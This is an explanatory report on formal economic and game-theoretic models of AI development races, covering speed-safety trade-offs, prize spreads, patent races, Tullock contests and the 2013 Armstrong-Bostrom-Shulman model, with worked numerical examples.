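# Winner-Take-All and Shared Prizes in Formal Models of AI Development Races

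## What a race model assumes and what it measures

An AI development race is a competition between laboratories, firms or states to be the first to build some advanced form of artificial intelligence. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study such races with formal models, small mathematical games in which each competitor's payoff depends on its own choice and its rivals' choices. The main question is when competitors will give up safety to finish first, and how this depends on the reward for winning, the number of competitors and their hostility to one another. Some models describe companies and others describe states, so this report calls any competitor a team.

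### The parts of a model

A modeller must first decide what the teams choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest race model written for AI, lets each team pick a level of safety between none and total, then subtracts that level from the team's capability to get its score. Other models give each team a budget to divide. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms split scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose only between safe and unsafe play each round, and safe play costs more and is slower.

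All three assume a speed-safety trade-off, in which resources or time spent on safety slow a team down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a firm that risks losing customers to a less cautious one if it delays a release for more testing. The trade-off can also arise without a divided budget. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research progresses at a fixed rate whatever the two firms do. The firms choose only how fast to advance capability, and danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety.

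A race model also needs a rule for picking the winner. Economists call this rule a contest success function, and it turns the teams' efforts or arrival dates into their chances of winning. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) uses a common one, in which each team's performance is raised to some power and a team's chance of winning is its share of the total. If the performances are 3 and 2, the better team wins 60% of the time when the power is 1, about 84% when it is 4, and always when it is infinite. The power measures decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar formula to arrival dates. At its baseline setting, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third when all three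 are level.

A model's results also depend on what the teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues solve their model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a team that overestimates its rival may raise the risk by putting too much into capability, while a team that discovers it is far behind may lower the risk by giving up.

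### Nash equilibrium

Modellers predict what the teams will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Two equally able teams race for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each picks a safety level, which is the chance that its AI works without a catastrophe if it wins. A catastrophe leaves both teams with nothing. If their safety levels are equal, each team has a 50% chance of winning. For each percentage point that one team's safety level is below the other's, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point.

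Suppose both teams begin at 100% safety, where each can expect 50 on average. If the first team cuts its safety to 75%, it wins three times in four and survives three-quarters of its wins, so it can expect 56.25. The second team's expectation falls to 25, and its best reply is to cut its safety to 62.5%, which raises its expectation to 39. The first team then does best at about 56% and the second at about 53%, and the cuts keep shrinking as both teams approach 50%. At that point neither team gains by changing its safety level. A team that went down to 40% would win 60% of the time but survive only 40% of its wins, for an expected 24 instead of 25, and going up to 60% would also yield 24. So 50% safety on both sides is a Nash equilibrium, although each team now expects half of what it had at the start and the race ends in catastrophe half the time. Both would prefer to stay at full safety,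 but each would then gain by lowering its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process as a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others.

A game can also have more than one equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race between two companies that each develop either safely or unsafely throughout. Two safe companies earn 59 each. An unsafe company with a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback, and the rival earns 5.4. Two unsafe companies earn 68 each, again if they avoid a setback. When the risk of a setback is below about 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. Above about 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those levels, both outcomes are equilibria because each company does best by matching the other. The model alone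 then does not determine whether the race is safe, and much depends on what each company expects its rival to do.

### The prize spread

In the example above, the loser received nothing. Suppose instead that, if no catastrophe happens, the winner receives W and the loser receives L. A team's expected gain from overtaking its rival is then the prize spread, W − L, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. With a winner-take-all prize, L is zero and the spread equals the whole prize. With a shared prize, the loser gets part of it, so the spread is smaller.

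The size of the payoffs enters on the other side of the decision, as the thing a catastrophe would destroy. In the two-team example, the equilibrium level of safety works out at W divided by twice the spread, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Winner receives | Loser receives | Prize spread | Safety in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 75% |
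| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Multiplying the prize by ten doesn't change how much safety teams choose here, because the gain from overtaking and the loss from a catastrophe both grow tenfold. Adding 50 to both the winner's and the loser's payoffs raises safety, because each team has more to lose but gains no more from overtaking. Halving the gap between the two payoffs while keeping the winner's the same is enough to stop teams from cutting safety at all.

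The spread need not be money. Armstrong and colleagues set the winner's payoff at 1 and the loser's at 1 minus the team's enmity, which is how much a team dislikes a rival's success, from 0 (indifferent to who wins) to 1 (a rival's win is as bad as a catastrophe). The spread in their model is therefore the enmity. In Gan's commercial version, every laboratory that survives keeps its value as a business, and the spread is the extra prize the winner collects.

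Writers use "winner-take-all" to describe two separate properties of a race, how the prize is divided and how reliably the best performer wins (its decisiveness). Gan applies the phrase to a race that the first laboratory to arrive is almost certain to win, even though the losers in his model keep something. Cason and colleagues apply it to any contest whose losers get nothing, including a lottery in which the weaker performer often wins.

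### Fixed and proportional shares

A loser can receive a fixed share of the prize, which is set in advance regardless of what the team did, or a proportional share, which grows with the team's own effort or speed. The theory of Cason and colleagues shows that the two affect the race quite differently. It compares a lottery, in which a team's chance of winning the whole prize is proportional to its performance, with a contest that divides the prize in the same proportions. A team that cares only about its average payoff has no reason to behave differently in the two contests. Extra effort raises its average winnings by the same amount whether it has a 60% chance of winning 100 or a guaranteed 60. With a prize of 100 and little random noise in performance, equilibrium effort is 34.6 in both contests, compared with 70.7 when the best performer is certain to win the whole prize.

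If the loser of the lottery is guaranteed 25 and the winner gets 75, the teams compete only for the difference of 50, and their effort is about 24.5 by the same formula. So a fixed share weakens the incentive to race, while a proportional share leaves it as strong as in a winner-take-all lottery. This comparison covers only effort, not danger, but the same logic applies to races in which speed earns the share.

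Some models combine these arrangements or have no winner. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, teams share a market benefit in proportion to their speed during the race, and the first to finish wins a final prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms never reach a finish line. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a firm always has something to gain by moving ahead.

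Researchers disagree about whether the real prize would go to one team. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews both sides. Those who expect a single winner cite a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and capability rises so fast that one state gains a decisive advantage. That state might remove a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. Economic growth could also speed up, letting the leader pull ahead in wealth as well as arms. The political scientist James Fearon is among those who doubt this, and argues that countermeasures could defeat such military plans even if a superintelligence drew them up. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, or note that even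 brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have any effect. Gan adds that customers in a commercial race can switch to a later model.

### Catastrophe and alignment difficulty

Modellers also differ over who suffers when an AI project goes wrong. A shared catastrophe destroys every team's payoff, whoever caused it. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues make this assumption by giving every team zero after a disaster. Gan makes it too, as do Fudenberg and Koh. A private setback hits only the team that took the risk. In the two-company game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the company with the most progress wins a prize of 100, then faces a random draw that can wipe out everything it has earned. The other company never faces the draw and keeps its earlier earnings, however unsafely it developed.

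Whether a failure is a private setback or a shared catastrophe changes what a team gains from being careful. When setbacks are private, a team's caution protects it, and its carelessness harms only itself. In a shared catastrophe, a careful team can still perish through a rival's mistake, and a careless team ignores the damage it does to others. In Gan's model with three laboratories, each laboratory bears only a third of the hazard that its extra speed adds. A result about private setbacks therefore does not automatically apply to human extinction.

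"Alignment difficulty", how hard it is to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, hides a similar ambiguity. It can mean any of these assumptions:

- How much speed a team gains by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues vary this by changing how much capability counts in the race. When capability counts for little, a small cut in safety can carry a team past its rivals.
- How likely catastrophe is. Gan runs his model once with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and once with 25%.
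- How fast safety work lowers that likelihood. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

"Alignment is hard" could mean that skimping on safety buys a lot of speed, that catastrophe is likely, or that safety work is unproductive, and these claims have different effects on the race. If skimping buys a lot of speed, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take fewer precautions. If catastrophe is likely enough, racing at full speed stops being an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The effect of more productive safety work differs between models. In Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety progress favours restraint. In Gan's, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by racing somewhat faster, which offsets part of the gain in safety. But they would also have no reason to slow down if safety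 research taught them nothing, because extra months would only lengthen their exposure to danger.

### What the models can show

A race model cannot supply the probability of disaster, because the danger is one of the modeller's assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the chance of disaster rises as the winning team takes fewer precautions. Gan takes his 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his numbers as a scenario, not estimates. He also assumes how fast the laboratories race and fits the decisiveness of the contest to match, so his figure for decisiveness is not a measurement of any market.

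Given its assumptions, a model can show the direction of a change's effect more reliably than the size. The laboratories in Gan's model race faster than they would under a common speed limit at both levels of danger he tries, but the resulting gap in the chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points at one level and 21 at the other.

Whether adding competitors raises or lowers the risk can depend on how the model represents the danger. In most versions of the 2013 model, adding teams makes disaster more likely. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who compete by pushing an unsafe activity further. All of them face destruction if the activity passes a threshold that none of them knows. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless.

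## Patent races and contests in economics, from 1979

Economists built formal models of races decades before anyone applied them to AI. The first models dealt with patents, which give the first inventor a legal monopoly and leave the others with nothing. Gan and other AI modellers build directly on these patent models. Other economists studied contests more generally, including lobbying, lawsuits and wars, and worked out what happens when the winner doesn't take everything.

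### Loury's patent race

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, models identical firms competing for one invention. Each firm decides once, at the start, how much to invest, and this investment sets its rate of discovery. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year has roughly a 0.5% chance of making the discovery in any hundredth of a year, and would need two years on average if it worked alone. The first firm to make the discovery wins a prize of fixed value. The others get nothing for their investment.

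Loury assumes that the firms' discovery times are independent, so their discovery rates add up. Two firms that each have a rate of 0.5 per year have a combined rate of 1, so the first discovery comes after one year on average. A firm's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the combined rate. This ratio is a contest success function, which makes Loury's race a contest.

Each firm weighs the cost of a higher discovery rate against the extra chance of winning. When another firm joins, a given increase in a firm's rate adds less to its chance of winning, so each firm invests less. Loury shows that the firms' combined rate still rises, so the discovery comes sooner.

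He also finds that the firms invest more than is best for the group. A firm that speeds up gains partly by reducing its rivals' chances of winning, and it has no reason to count their loss. For the same reason, too many firms enter the race.

### Costs that run until discovery

Loury's firms pay the whole cost in advance, as if buying a laboratory. *Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes only this assumption. Its firms pay a running cost, such as researchers' salaries, until one of them makes the discovery. As a result, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals.

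This happens because a firm that wins the patent also gives up its chance of winning later. More rivals make that later chance worth less, so the firm gains more by finishing now. A fast pace also costs less to maintain when rivals are likely to end the race soon.

To illustrate both results, suppose the patent is worth 100 and firms value future money as highly as present money. A firm with a rate of x pays 50x², either once at the start or every year until discovery.

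| When firms pay | Number of firms | Yearly rate per firm | Average wait for discovery | Average spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (Loury) | 2 | 0.50 | 12 months | 12.5 |
| | 5 | 0.40 | 6 months | 8.0 |
| | 10 | 0.30 | 4 months | 4.5 |
| Until discovery (Lee and Wilde) | 2 | 0.67 | 9 months | 16.7 |
| | 5 | 0.89 | 2.7 months | 8.9 |
| | 10 | 0.95 | 1.3 months | 4.7 |

In both halves of the table, more firms bring earlier discovery and lower average spending per firm, although the rate per firm falls in the upper half and rises in the lower half. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) therefore considers it somewhat misleading to call the two results opposites. Loury's spending is a lump sum, while Lee and Wilde's is a yearly flow. A firm's expected total spending can fall even as its yearly spending rises, an observation Vickers credits to the economist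 Jennifer Reinganum.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published another version of Loury's race in 1980. They simplified it by assuming that each firm ignores its own effect on the combined rate of discovery. Unlike Loury, they found that the number of firms entering the race could be either higher or lower than a planner would choose.

### Leaders and laggards

No firm is ever ahead in these early models. A firm that has searched for three years without success is as likely to make the discovery tomorrow as one that began this morning. Reinganum let firms vary their effort over time, but Vickers shows that this makes little difference once the prize is discounted in the same way as the costs. Over a long horizon, Reinganum's firms settle on the same constant rate of effort as Lee and Wilde's. Vickers concludes that these are not properly models of races, because past effort matters in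 a race.

Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) studied firms that see their rivals' progress and respond to it. Vickers's thesis describes several such models. In the first, which involves no chance, two firms advance towards a finish line in a series of moves. Usually one of them soon proceeds as though its rival did not exist. The laggard gives up because it can foresee that the leader would respond to any burst of effort and still win. A firm can discourage its rival with a smaller lead if it values the prize more, discounts the future less or does research more efficiently.

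Vickers then adds luck, so more effort makes a firm more likely to complete its next stage of research but doesn't guarantee it. In one version, the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. The firms compete hard only when they are close. Once one gains a lead, both reduce their effort markedly, though neither stops, and the leader becomes very likely to win. In another version, the prize goes to the first firm to complete a set number of stages, and the firms work hardest when they are level and have few stages left.

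The pace of a race depends on the gaps between competitors as well as their number. A second firm that is far behind may have little effect on the leader, but it may have a large effect if it catches up.

Competitors in the same race may also have different prize spreads, so that one has more reason to win than the other. Suppose that a monopolist earns 100 and that a new firm could enter its market with a patented invention, leaving each with 40. The monopolist keeps 100 if it wins the patent and gets 40 if it loses, a prize spread of 60. The new firm gets 40 if it wins and nothing if it loses, a spread of 40. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this kind of reasoning in 1982 to argue that a monopolist would outbid a newcomer for a patent. Reinganum objected that uncertainty about discovery could reverse the result, and Vickers found no fully satisfactory way to settle the dispute in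 models where firms choose their effort only once. Harris and Vickers also studied a firm that only wants to stop its rival from winning, and found that this aim gave it a strategic advantage.

### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock studied rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a privilege such as a monopoly instead of producing something. In 1980 he introduced a formula that many contest models have used since. If n teams spend x₁ to xₙ, team i's chance of winning is

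pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

Here r is the decisiveness of the contest. When r is 0, every team has the same chance of winning, whatever it spends. When r is 1, a team's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in a raffle where each unit of money buys one ticket.

Suppose that the winner receives W and every loser receives L. Team i's average payoff is then

L + pᵢ(W − L) − xᵢ

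The team is sure of L whatever happens, so it competes only for the prize spread, W − L. If every team is spending x, one more unit of spending by one team raises its chance of winning by r(n − 1)/(n²x). In equilibrium, that increase multiplied by the spread must equal the one unit it costs. Solving for x gives

x = r(n − 1)(W − L)/n²

Corchón derives this result in *The theory of contests* for the case where losers get nothing. The result also reproduces the upper half of the patent-race table. If a rate of x costs 50x², a firm's rate grows with the square root of its spending, so Loury's race without discounting is a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of one half. With two firms and a prize of 100, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 × 100/4, or 12.5.

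Now fix the total prize at V. The winner keeps a share f and the losers split the rest equally, so W is fV and L is (1 − f)V/(n − 1). The spread becomes V(nf − 1)/(n − 1), and each team spends

x = rV(nf − 1)/n²

With four teams, a total prize of 100 and a decisiveness of 1, the results are:

| Winner's share | Winner receives | Each loser receives | Spending per team | Average payoff per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
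| 100% | 100 | 0 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 75% | 75 | 8.33 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| 50% | 50 | 16.67 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Four teams competing for a winner-take-all prize of 100 spend a total of 75. If the total prize stays the same but the winner's share falls, spending falls linearly, reaching zero when all four teams receive equal shares. Each reduction in spending raises the teams' combined payoff by the same amount.

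An agreement that fixes the winner's share restrains a contest less as more teams join. With a winner-take-all prize, spending per team falls from 25 with two teams to 18.75 with four and 9 with ten, while total spending rises from 50 to 75 and then 90. If the winner keeps half and the losers split the rest, two teams spend nothing, because each gets half whether it wins or loses. With three teams, each loser gets only a quarter, so winning is worth twice as much as losing and each team spends about 5.6. Spending per team peaks at 6.25 with four teams and falls to 4 with ten, for a total of 40.

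#### When the equilibrium exists

The formula describes an equilibrium only if no team would rather quit. A team that spends nothing is sure to lose but still receives L. Competing brings an average gain of (W − L)/n, which covers the team's spending only if r is no greater than n/(n − 1). Schweinzer and Segev (2008), in *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests*, prove that if the prize is winner-take-all and cost is proportional to effort, this condition guarantees an equilibrium in which all teams spend the same. The same proof covers a prize whose losers all receive equal shares, because L is guaranteed.

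The limit on decisiveness is 2 for two teams and 1.33 for four, and it approaches 1 as the number of teams grows. At their limit, four teams spend 25 each and use up the whole prize of 100. Above the limit, the formula no longer applies because it gives spending higher than the teams' expected winnings. Teams may then choose their spending at random. Even below the limit, Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2011) show that some variants of Tullock's contest have several equilibria, including ones in which identical teams behave differently.

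#### Teams that value winning differently

Corchón also solves the contest for teams with different stakes, at a decisiveness of 1. If the monopolist has a spread of 60 and the newcomer has a spread of 40, the monopolist spends 14.4, the newcomer spends 9.6, and the monopolist wins 60% of the time. Teams with little to gain may not compete at all. If two teams each stand to gain 100 by winning, a third with the same costs competes only if it stands to gain more than 50.

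### Shares in proportion to effort

In the contests described so far, the losers' shares are fixed in advance. If a contest divides the prize in proportion to xᵢʳ, team i receives the fraction pᵢ of it for certain. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) distinguishes such share contests from winner-take-all contests, in which pᵢ is team i's probability of winning the whole prize.

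As Cason and colleagues' comparison showed, teams that care only about their average payoff behave alike in both, since that payoff is pᵢV − xᵢ either way. Fixed equal shares have a very different effect on the four teams with a prize of 100 and a decisiveness of 1:

- In a lottery for the whole prize, each team has a one-in-four chance of 100 and spends 18.75.
- In a proportional contest, each team receives 25 for certain and also spends 18.75.
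- With fixed equal shares, each team receives 25 for certain and spends nothing.

The teams receive the same amounts under the second and third arrangements, but they spend heavily when shares are proportional to spending, because a team that spent less than the others would receive less. An observer who saw only that the prize was divided equally could not tell whether there had been a costly race for it. Mixed arrangements lead to spending between these levels. If half of the prize were divided into fixed equal shares and the other half in proportion to spending, each team would spend about 9.4.

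The equivalence fails for teams that dislike risk, since they prefer a certain 25 to a one-in-four chance of 100. Their behaviour in the lottery is also harder to predict. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) gives an example in which identical risk-averse contestants have one equilibrium with equal efforts and others with unequal efforts. Experimenters have since tested other reasons why real people may depart from the theory.

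### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula, each team's chance of winning depends on the ratio between the teams' efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares it with formulas that depend on the difference. His version replaces each term xᵢʳ in Tullock's formula with e^(kxᵢ), where k measures decisiveness, so only the differences between the teams' efforts affect their chances.

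Suppose two teams spend 2 and 1. With r and k equal to 1, the bigger spender wins 67% of the time under the ratio form and 73% under the difference form. If they spend 102 and 101 instead, its chance falls to just over 50% under the ratio form but remains 73% under the difference form.

The two forms also differ in how they treat a team that spends nothing. Under the ratio form, that team is certain to lose to any rival that spends something, however little. Under the difference form, it still has a chance of winning, which in this example is 27% against a rival that spends 1. A team therefore loses less by giving up, and the contest can end up with hardly any competition. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, by Ewerhart and Sun, finds that at most one player makes any effort when luck plays a large or moderate part. When luck plays a small part, some players may choose their effort at random.

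Which form fits depends on the race. The ratio form gives the same answer whether a modeller measures effort in dollars or cents, but the difference form does so only if k is adjusted to match. When teams compete on arrival dates, however, a one-month lead might reasonably count the same after two years as after ten, as it does in the difference form. Gan's 2026 model uses the difference form, with arrival dates in place of spending. A simpler difference form, from Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale (2000), raises a team's chance of winning by a fixed amount for each unit of its lead.

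Hirshleifer's version, like Tullock's, has the questionable property that the relative chances of two competitors don't change if a third withdraws. Corchón gives a counterexample from a sports league in which each pair of teams plays two matches. The first team always takes more points than the second from the matches between them. But the second always beats the third, while the first is equally likely to win both of its matches against the third or lose both. The first and second teams each win the league half the time, although the first would always win if the third team withdrew.

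### One prize or several

Economists who study prizes usually look for ways to get the most effort from contestants. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen (1981) modeled pay within a firm as a contest in which the best worker wins a promotion. They showed that, for workers who don't mind risk, effort depends on the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay, and that an employer who sets the right gap can get the same effort as piece rates would produce. Widening the gap does not always benefit the firm, because it must compensate workers for the extra effort.

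Schweinzer and Segev show that a single prize draws the most effort from a fixed budget if the contestants are identical, Tullock's formula applies and the equilibrium exists. In their calculations for four contestants and a decisiveness of 1, every 10 units in the first prize add about 1.9 to each contestant's effort, and every 10 in the second prize add about 1.0. Money in the third prize reduces effort slightly, and every 10 units for last place reduce it by 2.7. Effort therefore depends on which losers share the prize. It is about 14.6 if the winner and the runner-up each receive 50, but 6.25 if the winner receives 50 and the three losers split the other 50.

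Offering several prizes can also sustain an equilibrium in a highly decisive contest where a single prize would not. With four contestants, an equilibrium exists up to a decisiveness of 1.33 with a single prize, and up to about 2.8 when all four receive nearly equal prizes, with slightly less for last place. Contestants can then gain from staying in the contest even if they don't come first.

The case for a single prize is weaker when contestants differ in ability. A weak contestant may not try for a prize it expects to lose, and a strong one can then win without much effort. A second prize gives the weak contestant a reason to try. Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela (2001) found that several prizes can be better when contestants know only their own ability and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs* (Zhang,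 2024) gives the exact condition under which a single prize is best in that setting. When that condition fails, the designer may prefer several prizes of descending size.

How prizes should be divided also depends on how reliably the best performer wins. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) studied identical contestants in a contest that the best performer always wins. They found that when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, a designer does best by giving equal prizes to everyone except the contestant in last place.

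These results imply that a single prize would be the worst choice for slowing a race between equal teams. In an uneven race, however, a prize for second place might increase total effort by keeping a laggard in competition with the leader. Sharing the prize reliably reduces effort only if the shares leave teams no reason to compete for a better place.

Vincenzo Denicolò and Luigi Franzoni (2010) asked whether a firm that makes an invention second should share the market with the first, and favoured the winner-take-all rule in a broad range of circumstances. Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu (2017) studied contestants who don't know whether an invention is possible and gradually lose hope if nobody succeeds. If the organiser announces each success at once, a winner-take-all prize produces the most innovation. But the organiser can sometimes do better by keeping successes secret until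 the deadline and dividing the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded. Contestants then don't learn that their rivals have failed, so they are less likely to conclude that the task is impossible, and a late success still earns something.

### What changes when speed costs safety

In all these models, a team spends its own resources on effort. The effort may be wasteful, as when companies lobby for a monopoly, or useful to the public, as when a patent race produces a medicine sooner. Corchón observes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many of the wasteful contests but might subsidise research contests. A team's extra effort does not endanger its rivals or the public in either case.

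An AI team can gain speed by taking less care, but a resulting catastrophe would harm everyone else too. Fudenberg and Koh say this shared danger distinguishes their model from earlier models of research races. Firms in their model pay nothing for faster development, so only the danger can give them a reason to slow down. Loury found that more firms bring the discovery sooner, which benefits the people waiting for it. With AI, an earlier discovery could also leave less time to make the technology safe.

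Changing the payoffs also has different effects in a Tullock contest than in the earlier example of two teams choosing their safety levels. In a Tullock contest, multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes the teams spend ten times as much, while giving every team an extra 50, win or lose, has no effect because the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing stays the same. In the earlier example, multiplying the payoffs by ten made no difference, and the extra 50 made both teams more careful.

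## The first AI race model, 2013

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published Armstrong and colleagues' model as a technical report in October 2013, and a journal version followed in 2016. Later modellers have often built on it. Gan credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reuses its equations.

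### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability, which measures how fast it could build AI if it took no precautions. Capability reflects talent, money and other resources that a team can't change during the race. Each team independently draws its capability at random from the range between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.

Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score always builds AI first, so the race is as decisive as possible. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

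If the AI works, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. After a disaster, every team receives 0.

If one team has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.6, and both choose a safety level of 0.5, their scores are 0.4 and 0.1. The stronger team wins, and its AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The weaker team could win by cutting its safety level below 0.2, but its AI would then have a more than 80% chance of causing a disaster.

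This danger gives even a selfish team a reason to be careful. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains why in a comment on the book's version of the model. A team that spends nothing on safety is competing to take over a world that will be worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something more valuable.

Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium in three cases that differ in what the teams know. In the first two, they consider what a team would gain and lose by cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. At an equilibrium below total safety, the gain and the loss are equal.

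### No information

In one scenario, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because researchers knew their own resources but didn't know how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. With more rivals there are more teams to overtake, but any one team is less likely to be near the front, and the two effects cancel out.

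Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI works, which happens with probability s. The gain from the cut is therefore seε/μ. The loss is ε/n, because a team's safety matters only if it wins. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as teams join because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions count, while the gain from cutting them stays the same.

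### Private information

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its safety can then depend on x. In equilibrium, more capable teams have higher scores, so a team wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

A team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable. The number it can expect to overtake depends on how tightly the scores are packed. If safety rises with capability at a rate of s′, a rival whose capability is higher by some small amount has a score that is higher by only 1 − s′ times that amount. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by

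ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying this by se gives the gain from the cut. The loss is ε times the team's original chance of winning. Setting them equal and cancelling the common terms leaves

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′)

The solution is a safety level proportional to capability:

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. To check this when μ is 1, take a team with a capability of 0.8. Its rival's score is half the rival's capability, so that score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. At a safety level of 0.4, the team scores 0.4, wins 80% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.32. The expected payoff falls to 0.3 if the team lowers its safety level to 0.3, which makes it certain to win, or raises it to 0.5, which cuts its chance of winning to 60%.

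### Public information

When every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (the Greek letter delta). Suppose that the leader chooses a safety level of s. The second team can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which gives the leader a safety level of

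s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1.

The second team's choice also limits how careful the leader can be. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* shows that the second team's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 60% safety and the second team chooses 30%. Their scores are then level, apart from the tiny margin the leader needs to win, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

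### The chance of disaster

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. The calculation is simplest when μ is too low for any team to reach total safety. With private information, the winner's average capability is nμ/(n + 1). With public information, its average lead is μ/(n + 1). Putting these into the safety formulas gives:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Holds when μ is below |
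|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | en |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/((n + 1)e) | e |

For higher values of μ, the risk is zero with no information. With private information it is

(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ)

and with public information it is

1 − μ/((n + 1)e) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / ((n + 1)eμⁿ)

When μ is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

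| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

For two teams with an enmity of 1, the calculations are 1 − 1/2, 1 − 2/(3 × 2) and 1 − 1/3. With an enmity of 0.5, the private case is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or about 0.56. In the public case, μ is now greater than e, so the longer formula applies and gives 1 − 1/1.5 + 0.125/1.5, or about 0.42.

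A disaster leaves every team with nothing, so these percentages are also the average share of the prize's value that the race destroys. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team's expected payoff would be 0.2 if all chose total safety, but it is 0.04 in equilibrium.

### Enmity and the prize spread

Armstrong and colleagues describe e as hostility, but the equations don't depend on how the teams feel. A loser receives 1 − e and behaves the same way whether it dislikes the winner or gets a smaller share of the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* therefore treats a higher e as a move towards winner-take-all, and shows that payments by the winner work like a reduction in e.

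If the winner receives W and each loser receives L, the equivalent enmity is (W − L)/W, the prize spread divided by the winner's payoff. An enmity of 1 means the prize is winner-take-all, while 0.5 means each loser gets half as much as the winner, as when two teams split a prize two to one. With no information, equilibrium safety becomes μW/(n(W − L)). For two teams and a μ of 1, this is W/(2(W − L)), the same formula as in the earlier example of two equally able teams.

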